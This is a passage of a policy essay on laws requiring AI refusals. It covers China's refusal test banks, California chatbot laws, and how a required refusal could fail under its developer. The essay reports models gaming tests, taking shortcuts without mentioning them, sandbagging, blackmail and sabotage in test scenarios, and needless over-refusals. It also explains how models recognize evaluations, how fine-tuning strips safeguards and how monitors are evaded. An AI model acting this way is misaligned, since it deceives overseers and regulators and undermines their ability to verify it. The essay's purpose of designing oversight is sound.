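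These laws may also be challenged in court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the Second Amendment posed little threat to the California bill, because the bill regulated sales of machines, not guns. They were less sure about the First Amendment. Courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, so a law that forces a company to install particular software might count as compelled speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that code for printing guns is protected only if it serves an expressive purpose. That ruling would help states defend their laws if other courts applied the same reasoning to blocking software.

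## AI refusals that law already requires, and proposals to bind developers

China already requires chatbots to refuse certain questions and uses a numerical test to check whether they do. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a generative AI service to the public. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. California has passed looser rules than China's for chatbots that might encourage suicide. Both sets of rules cover what a model does for its users, but some legal scholars also want models to refuse illegal requests from the companies that build them.

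### Two banks of questions

The Chinese test comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. A company needs two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions its model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of 17 kinds of risk. Eight of these are under the heading of socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. The other nine are kinds of discrimination.

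The second bank contains questions the model should not refuse. Many concern subjects that a cautious company might avoid, such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs.

The company draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those from the first bank and no more than 5 percent of those from the second, so it would fail if it refused everything or answered everything. Neither of the American laws on 3D printers sets a limit on failures to refuse or on mistaken refusals.

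A sample of 300 is large enough to catch a model that falls moderately short. A model that refused 92 percent of such questions overall would pass the first part only about 3 percent of the time. A bigger weakness is that the company writes the questions. It also runs the test, unless it chooses to hire an assessment agency. If the company runs the test, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legality must sign the report, which the company submits when it registers.

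This is close to self-attestation, but the regulator does not have to take the company's word. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese officials were also questioning models directly. After an important update, the company must organize another in-house assessment. This rule is stricter than the American one for changes made to cars during production.

The Standardization Administration of China's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It keeps the same question bank sizes, samples and pass rates, and requires the questions to cover every language the service supports. It also suggests that companies use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then retest it. This is sensible safety training, but a company learns little from a passing result if it trained the model on the test questions.

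The pass rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", and a catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes the standard as recommended. The legal force comes from the government's Interim Measures on generative AI, and SESEC describes the 2024 document as setting a clear standard for the assessment those measures require. A company could try to satisfy the regulator another way, but it cannot launch without the regulator's approval. Some of the companies taking the test, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the 2025 standard.

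### What Chinese models refuse

Outside researchers have found that Chinese models often refuse political questions. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to models from China and elsewhere. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the time and the Western ones 0 to 3 percent. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just more cautious or less capable in general. These figures do not show that the models would fail the 5 percent limit, because that limit applies to questions the company has chosen as ones its model should answer.

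*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in the place they concerned. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the place was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organize, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese internet censorship similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together. However, the models also refused some requests for plain criticism that was unlikely to help anyone organize. The experiments cannot show that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese and American models also differ in training data and design.

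Chinese models vary a great deal in how often they refuse. *R1dacted* (2025) gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B 10,030 prompts used to study censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model, and QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, mostly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Alibaba may rely more on filters in its public service than on training, or the model may have given evasive answers that did not count as clear refusals.

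Filters produce some of DeepSeek's refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes questions sent to R1 through the company's own service that returned an error message, "Content Exists Risk", instead of an answer. Somebody who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere avoids such a filter, but not the refusals that the developer trained into the parameters. Liu and colleagues found the difference between China and other places even in models with public parameters.

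*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, apparently because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, refused six questions about Nintendo, although Nintendo's report contained nothing politically sensitive. In the main results, Chinese models refused in only 18 of 23,736 attempts, but no model from outside China refused anything.

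In February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek published R1, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity said the retraining had not weakened the model's reasoning. The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so no law required Perplexity to keep the original behavior. Most people outside China would probably call the change an improvement, but the same kind of retraining could remove refusals they want to keep.

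### California's protocol

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), a company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the company "maintains a protocol" for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol.

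This provision requires companies to maintain a protocol, so a company that has published a reasonable one has not automatically broken the law if its chatbot encourages a user to harm himself. The user's lawyers would have to show that the company was not really maintaining the protocol, or that the protocol was never a serious attempt at prevention. They might do better under ordinary negligence law, which the act leaves in place. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

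From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret because it leaves out users who needed a referral and did not get one.

The California Legislature also passed a much stricter bill, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have banned offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence. Almost any chatbot built on a language model is capable of this to some degree, because training it to refuse makes such responses less likely but not impossible. A court that read the words literally could have banned nearly all of them for children. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but promised to build on SB 243, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

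He signed the resulting bill, Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps the protocol requirement for all users and adds rules for children that begin in July 2027. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a long list of behaviors, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in the child, and claiming to be conscious. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

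This is more demanding than requiring a protocol, but it doesn't require a particular outcome, since a company that took reasonable measures would comply even if those measures sometimes failed. Unlike the Chinese standard, the law sets no refusal rate that a chatbot must reach. It does require a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and independent audits beginning by 2029. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032.

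### Agents that would refuse their own developers

*Law-Following AI* goes well beyond both by proposing that AI agents should refuse illegal orders from their principals, including developers. It is mainly concerned with agents that do government work. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, partly because they fear punishment and partly because they respect the law. An agent that served only its principal's interests would obey such orders whenever the principal seemed able to get away with it. *Law-Following AI* calls such agents "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed by them would be more prone to tyranny. Fines and lawsuits are a weak safeguard there, because legal immunity often protects governments and their officials.

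For such uses, the article suggests that anyone deploying an agent should first have to show that it follows the law, much as a carmaker needs a certificate before selling a car. It also discusses technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing systems.

One proposal would put legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that telling an AI to follow the law currently means little because an AI, like a cow, has no legal duties. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but that comparison is harder to make when an agent copies itself or talks to hundreds of people at once. Lawmakers could require a refusal without resolving this problem by putting the duty on the developer, as they could with a copier's maker. When the agent acts for a person or a company, the law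 can define what the agent must refuse by reference to that principal's own duties.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, makes a related argument. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups failed because too few did. If AI systems could do that work, a small group, for example a head of government or the leaders of an AI company, would need far fewer willing people. The paper therefore calls for models to refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks. It also warns of secret loyalties, in which someone inside a developer trains a model to covertly serve that person.

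### The theory of gatekeepers

Lawyers have long used a similar idea against fraud. In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analyzed gatekeeper liability, which penalizes people who could have stopped someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. For example, a company that wants to sell shares to the public generally needs an accountant to approve its books, so the law can hold the accountant responsible for approving false ones.

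Kraakman set out four conditions for such a duty. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter a serious wrong, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to refuse. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for help elsewhere.

The New York court order against Bosch fits this theory well, because a carmaker that wanted a defeat device would have some trouble replacing Bosch. An AI developer can be a gatekeeper in the same way when a customer wants help with a crime. The developer can train its model to refuse, and the law can penalize a developer that fails to do so.

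The theory fits much less well when the developer is the wrongdoer. An accountant has a license, savings and a reputation to lose, but a model has none of these, so any penalty falls on the developer, whom the law was already trying to deter. The developer can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, whereas a company can fire an accountant but cannot change her mind or erase her memory. Kraakman's third condition therefore fails unless someone other than the developer can prevent or expose the retraining.

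### What developers promise

Some developers already tell their models to refuse some requests, even from the developers themselves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It also tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The late 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority, and its highest rules override any message the model receives, including OpenAI's own system messages.

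These promises are useful, partly because outsiders can compare a model's behavior with them. But they are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its document. Anthropic's constitution covers its main publicly available models and states that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Both documents mainly limit what someone can get by asking the model, and neither prevents the company that wrote it from training a different model.

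### When the state chooses the refusals

The most serious political objection to requiring refusals is that governments may choose bad ones. China is the obvious example, and Russia may be another. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. According to the study, a refusal need not be deliberate censorship, since some models just replied that they did not know the person. An agent trained to follow whatever law applies would also follow a censorship law, and could report or obstruct dissidents more thoroughly than human officials do.

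*Law-Following AI* bases its case partly on the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws, and puts more weight on constitutional law and the core of criminal law than on niche rules. That answer is reasonable in a working democracy but not very reassuring elsewhere. China required political refusals on its own initiative, so democracies would not prevent such rules by declining to require refusals themselves. But if democracies did require refusals, they could make such rules seem normal, and they would be building inspection methods that a later government could use for other purposes.

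Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring refusals only for a short, public list of serious wrongs, and by changing the list only through legislation. Making the list public matters because censorship by refusal is hard to see. Liu and colleagues note that anyone can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal.

### Needless refusals and unclear law

Models may also refuse too much, as the Moutai and Nintendo cases suggest. A company penalized for forbidden answers but not for needless refusals will prefer to refuse. As with gun parts, even a low error rate produces many false alarms when forbidden requests are rare. China's second question bank is a good remedy in principle, and other countries could copy it without copying the contents of the first. The second bank would work better if someone other than the developer chose its questions.

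The law is often unclear. European and English judges disagreed about software that weakens emissions controls in the cold, so an AI agent asked to write it would have had no settled answer to rely on. But an agent asked in 2007 to add the American test cycles to Volkswagen's "acoustic" function would have had much clearer grounds to refuse. *Law-Following AI* accepts that agents should perhaps take some legal risks, as people do, and suggests that they could consult lawyers in hard cases. It leaves open exactly which laws they should follow. A duty to refuse only clear and serious crimes would avoid many of these disputes, but it would also allow wrongdoing that a clever lawyer could defend.

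### A gatekeeper that its developer trains

None of these replies addresses the fact that the developer controls the model. The best answer is that a refusal can still be useful if it forces the developer to take an extra step. An executive who could get illegal help by typing a request would not need to involve anyone else. If the model refuses, he has to have it retrained, which at present usually means involving engineers and leaving records. Some engineers may object, and investigators may later find the records.

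Volkswagen's engineers objected to the software and left records that helped prosecutors, but they built it anyway, and for years none of them told an American regulator.

The extra step may also become easier to take in secret as AI agents do more of the training of new models, because fewer people will need to know. Those agents could refuse to remove the safeguards from a successor, unless the developer has already retrained them.

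## How a required AI refusal could fail in its developer's hands

Suppose a law required an AI model to refuse to help anyone, including its developer, seize power illegally, and a regulator tested the model and approved it. The refusal could still be missing when it mattered. The developer could retrain the model after approval, offer the public a different version from the one the regulator tested, or keep internal copies that never refuse. It could also train the model to refuse little beyond the test questions. The model itself could behave differently when it detects a test.

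All of these have counterparts among cars, appliances and recorders. For AI, most of the evidence comes from experiments and developers' own reports, and little of it involves anyone trying to evade a law.

### Retraining after approval

Volkswagen used a recall to change the software in cars that regulators had already approved. An AI developer can change an approved model more thoroughly by training it further.

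In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to break its safety training. Even fine-tuning on harmless material weakened the safety training somewhat.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive retraining. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with public parameters, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. It applied nine kinds of modification and discarded any attempt that lowered a model's score on a test of general ability by more than a tenth. It scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. After the most effective modification, every model scored above 0.74. The models were small, with up to about 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures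 may not hold for the largest ones.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared inventors' results for such defenses with those of outside testers. The inventors often report that a defense withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers found that the best defenses withstood several hundred.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a sturdier approach, filtering dangerous material out of the text a model first learns from. Models that had never learned about certain biological threats withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. This is promising protection against outsiders who download a model, but it does much less against the developer, which can train another model on the unfiltered text. Filtering also works only where the harm depends on specialized knowledge, and an official who wants help drafting illegal orders may need very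 little.

Refusals can also weaken unintentionally from one version to the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the new model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. A regulator that saw a similar decline after approval could not tell from the numbers alone whether the developer had intended it.

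### The version the public gets

In 1972 Ford's staff did unauthorized maintenance on the prototypes they were testing for certification, so those cars no longer represented the ones customers would buy. Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 raised a similar question about whether the AI model being tested is the same as the one released.

Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That put it in second place, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, though not prominently. Users soon noticed that the ranked model wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, unlike the downloadable one.

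LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and it changed its rules. The public version of the model came 32nd when LMArena ranked it a few days later. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and that the one first ranked was optimized for chat and also performed well on LMArena. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate rumor that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions.

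The same substitution would fool a regulator that tested whatever copy the developer supplied, although Meta broke no law and LMArena measures popularity, which has little to do with refusals. Outsiders could compare the two Llama versions because Meta had published one of them. But most leading models run only on computers the developer controls, so customers cannot easily check which version they are using.

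Even an honest developer may struggle to say what "the version" is. Anthropic offers one set of parameters as two products with different safeguards, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. When Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic may pass the conversation to a less capable model. Doing so made the results slightly worse on several measures in Anthropic's audits, but the instructions it adds on its website made the model handle harmful requests better. A regulator could therefore get different refusal rates from the same parameters, depending on whether it tested the website or the bare model. The law would have to specify which of these needs approval.

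### Copies that never refuse

The Audio Home Recording Act let manufacturers sell professional recorders without the copying limit it otherwise required. AI developers similarly keep versions of their models that do not refuse requests, for good reasons.

During training, Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version of its model that has no safeguards. Evaluators can't measure how much a model knows about biological weapons if it declines their questions, so the company uses the helpful-only version for some of those tests. It also gives outside evaluators versions trained to avoid harm, versions without that training, or both. Google gives vetted cybersecurity defenders access to its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual guardrails, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

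These copies weaken the argument that a required refusal would at least force a developer to take an extra step. An executive who wanted illegal help would only need access to a copy that his colleagues had already made for safety testing, so he would not have to persuade engineers to retrain the public model.

Banning copies without the refusal would remove one of the best ways to find out what a model can do. But a law that required approval only for the public model would miss the copy that insiders could most easily misuse. If lawmakers want a refusal to bind the developer, they will have to decide who may use the versions without it, and for what.

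### Refusals that fit the test

One washing machine in the ANTICSS project used far less energy at the official test load of 5 kilograms than at 6. Similarly, a developer that trains a model on requests very like the regulator's could produce one that refuses those requests much more reliably than slightly different ones. The developer might do this in good faith.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attempt at Anthropic. The researchers placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

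| Added training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| A model resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with better explanations of why the model resists | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| A model advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

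Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits of other situations. The advice examples produced the best overall result in one of these audits, although they were much less like the test and the largest set contained about 28 times as much text.

Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released, on cases similar to those in the test. The model almost never chose blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

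The researchers studied what a model does on its own initiative, not how it answers a forbidden request, but there is no obvious reason why a refusal could not be narrow in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall. A developer that trained on a regulator's sample questions could pass the test and sincerely but wrongly believe that its model had learned the rule.

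The advice examples are more encouraging because they suggest that a developer who wants a broad refusal has some idea of how to train one. No one could tell from the test alone which kind of training the developer had chosen, since both reduced misbehavior to about 1 percent.

### Recognizing a test

Nobody has to build anything like Volkswagen's acoustic condition into a language model for it to tell tests from ordinary use.

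In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the best model overall would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks, the best result was about 95 percent.

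*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models with newer transcripts and with questions chosen to suit each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored highest. The methods differed too much to compare these scores directly with the 2025 ones, but the trend within each company suggests that recognition will not fade as models improve.

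A model could behave differently during tests without being very accurate at recognizing them. Volkswagen's early software treated every trip as a test until something ruled that out. A model that refused whenever it couldn't rule out a test would also pass nearly every test.

These scores come from asking a model directly, so they don't show how often it considers the question unprompted or changes its behavior as a result. Developers' reports provide more evidence on this. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of mentioning a possible test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models had.

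A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers looked for this in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, reports signs that the model suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the researchers' main set of behavioral tests. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again described rates of test recognition as "significant, and not always verbalized".

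Recognizing a test matters most if it changes what the model does, and Li and colleagues cite some evidence that it can. In several experiments, researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, and the model's safety-related behavior changed.

In its analysis of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. In one simulated conversation, the model dealt well with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The tool's output described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. In other cases, the output suggested that the model had taken the situation for a fake test of whether it would refuse, and the model complied anyway. These examples do not show how common either pattern is, because Anthropic chose mostly transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, many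 from an early version of the model. Anthropic did not think the examples indicated significant misalignment.

The cases in which the model complied have no parallel at Volkswagen, where a car whose software mistook an ordinary trip for a test ran cleaner and the mistake harmed nobody. A model that complies because it thinks a request is fake may also comply with a real request that looks fake, which would be dangerous. Testing such a model would make its refusal look weaker than it is.

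### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model has recognized a test or is cheating on a task. A mistake at Google shows how training can make this reasoning less reliable as evidence.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized a model for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying the grader without properly doing the task. The penalty also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

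The model had not become more honest in its work. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent during the run, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If all these figures describe the same shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the beginning, and the number it took silently rose from 11 to 46.

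In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A Bosch employee reportedly advised Volkswagen to remove the description of the cheating functions from its documentation. Google's penalty had a similar effect on its model's reasoning, although Google wanted the opposite. Lawmakers could cause the same problem if they punished a developer whenever its model's reasoning mentioned a test, because the easiest way to comply would be to train the model not to mention tests.

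### Purpose when nobody wrote the code

Someone at Volkswagen put the test cycles into the engine software, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone deciding that it should. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score, and a model may score better if it can work out how it is being graded. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who found that OpenAI's o3 began reasoning about how it was being graded as a result of training meant only to make it more capable.

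This creates a problem for any legal definition that depends on purpose, like the English High Court's, which requires that a defeat device be meant to work better under test. If a model learned by itself to refuse in tests and comply elsewhere, its developer may not have intended it. A court could ask about the model's own purpose, but the law has no settled way to attribute one to it. The model might then fall outside the ban, even though it would be as dangerous as one whose developer had intended this behavior.

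A purpose test would also help a developer that planned the failure. The test cycles stored in Volkswagen's software revealed its purpose, but nobody can yet read a developer's intentions from a model's parameters, and deliberate training might leave much the same traces as an accident. Prosecutors would have to rely on training records, messages and witnesses, and a team smaller and more discreet than Volkswagen's might leave very little of that evidence.

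Lawmakers could extend the ban to a developer that learns its model behaves better in tests and releases it anyway. But a company that measures whether its model recognizes tests and publishes the results, as Anthropic does, would then be easier to prosecute than one that never measured this. New York's court order against Bosch addresses part of this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Requiring developers by law to take the measurement would address more of it.

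It is probably better to define the violation by its effect, as the American rule on defeat devices does. The developer chose the training, profits from the model and is in the best position to look for differences between its behavior in tests and in use, so it is reasonable to hold the developer responsible even for differences it didn't intend. The objection, familiar from the diesel cases, is that a strict version of this rule would make almost every product illegal, since few models are likely to behave identically in both settings.

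An allowance like the one in Europe's road test for cars would help, but lawmakers would have to choose carefully whether to measure how often a model refuses forbidden requests or how often it complies with them. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of forbidden requests in a test and 90 percent in ordinary use. Its refusal rate falls by only eight percentage points, but it complies with five times as many requests, 10 in 100 instead of 2. Europe's first allowance for diesels let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The same multiple would let the model comply with only about 4 in 100.

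The developer's purpose would still matter when a court set the penalty. A developer that deliberately trained its model to deceive a regulator would deserve a much heavier fine than one that failed to notice that its model had learned to do so.

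## Which checks could show that a required AI refusal is really there

The most direct check is to send the model forbidden requests and count how many it answers. The number of requests an examiner needs to send depends on how rare failures are and whether the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model wrongly complies with 1 percent of the requests it should refuse. A single test has a 99 percent chance of missing the problem, and the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is 0.99 to the power *n*. With 299 tests, this falls just below 5 percent, so an examiner has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. For any small failure rate, the number of tests needed for a 95 percent chance is about 3 divided by the rate.

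If the model recognizes 90 percent of tests and always refuses in those, only the other 10 percent can reveal a failure. The failure rate in the examiner's results then drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and she needs 2,995 requests.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Failure rate in the test | Tests needed for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 299 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
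| 99% | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| All | 0 | No number is enough |

A computer can easily send 30,000 requests, but writing 30,000 realistic and varied ones is much harder. They need to vary because the arithmetic assumes independent tests. An examiner who asks one question in 299 wordings learns a lot about how the system handles that question, but little about how it handles others.

A rule that failed any model for complying with even one of 299 forbidden requests would also fail some good models. A model that complied with only 0.1 percent of such requests would fail about a quarter of the time. China's standard is much more lenient, letting a model answer up to 15 of 300 questions it should refuse. A regulator could better separate good models from bad ones by using a larger sample and allowing a small number of failures.

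The requests also have to resemble the ones the law covers. If a model must refuse its own developer, the examiner has to send requests that appear to come from the developer's executives, through the tools those executives use, which an ordinary customer can't do.

Random sampling is very unlikely to find a secret trigger. If someone had trained a model to stop refusing whenever a request contained a particular string of eight letters, the examiner would have to find that one string among about 209 billion.

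### Four teams and a planted objective

Examiners with inside access to a model can use other checks. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this access helps by planting an objective in a model at Anthropic. The researchers trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, by exploiting flaws those programs supposedly had. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

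Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for concerning behavior and its cause. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send messages and read the replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret.

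The experiment used only one model and four teams, so the result could partly reflect skill or luck. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, which greatly helped anyone who searched it. A developer trying to fool a regulator would not hand over those documents. The experiment therefore supports access to complete training data more strongly than access to the parameters alone.

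*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is less encouraging. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One group of researchers trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second group could not reliably tell which ones did, even by examining the models' internal activity. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

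An examiner cannot easily use this method to detect a fake refusal. A little further training weakens the refusals of nearly any model, so even if a model starts complying afterward, its original refusals may have been real.

Testers cannot learn some of the most useful facts by questioning the finished model. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

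Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining only the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like the 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, sells the sort of evaluation the paper recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument also holds for required refusals, since some copies of a model never reach the public.

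### Is the tested model the one in use?

An examiner who has approved a model can compute a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if even one parameter changes. If the developer later produces a file with the same hash, the developer still has the approved model, but could be using a different one to answer customers.

Outsiders can look for a substituted model by comparing answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to commercial services running Meta's Llama models and to reference copies, then tested whether the two sets of answers plausibly came from the same model. For 11 of 31 services, the answers differed from those of the version Meta had released. The method needs a reference copy, so for a closed model, the regulator or a trusted party would have to hold one. It would also tend to miss a change that affected only rare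 requests, because the two models would answer everything else alike.

An examiner with inside access could pick real conversations at random from the developer's logs and rerun them on the approved copy with the same settings. If the approved model wrote the original replies, the new ones should match them almost word for word, apart from small differences caused by how different computers handle numbers. This check is reliable only if the logs are accurate and complete, and customers may object to a regulator reading their conversations.

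A stronger method uses chips that can sign a statement of which program and parameters they have loaded. Some processors already offer versions of this. Every server would need such a chip, and the statement would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions.

None of these methods would find a private copy of a model on an undeclared machine. Training a leading model from scratch takes a huge number of chips, which are hard to hide, but removing refusals from an existing model takes very few.

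Training records could narrow this gap. For each run, a developer could record the model version it started from, the data, the computing power used and the person who ordered it. An examiner could then choose part of the run, repeat it from a saved version on the recorded data, and see whether she got the same result. She could also check whether the training data included the regulator's test questions. To look for unrecorded runs, she could compare the recorded ones with the company's total chip use, although this would miss a small run.

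Ford's own logs showed its unauthorized maintenance in 1972, so records can catch people who don't think to falsify them. A more careful person would leave their run out of the logs.

### The evaluators now inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to two leading developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access" and would publish their own risk assessments. Six of them have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff.

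Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

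The first major result, in November, was an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evidently, a company can still withhold a lot of evidence under narrow redaction categories. But readers at least know the evidence exists and have METR's conclusions.

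OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table uses descriptions from OpenAI and the four organizations involved.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Main question |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? |
| METR | What misbehavior occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and do its monitors work? |
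| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behavior? |
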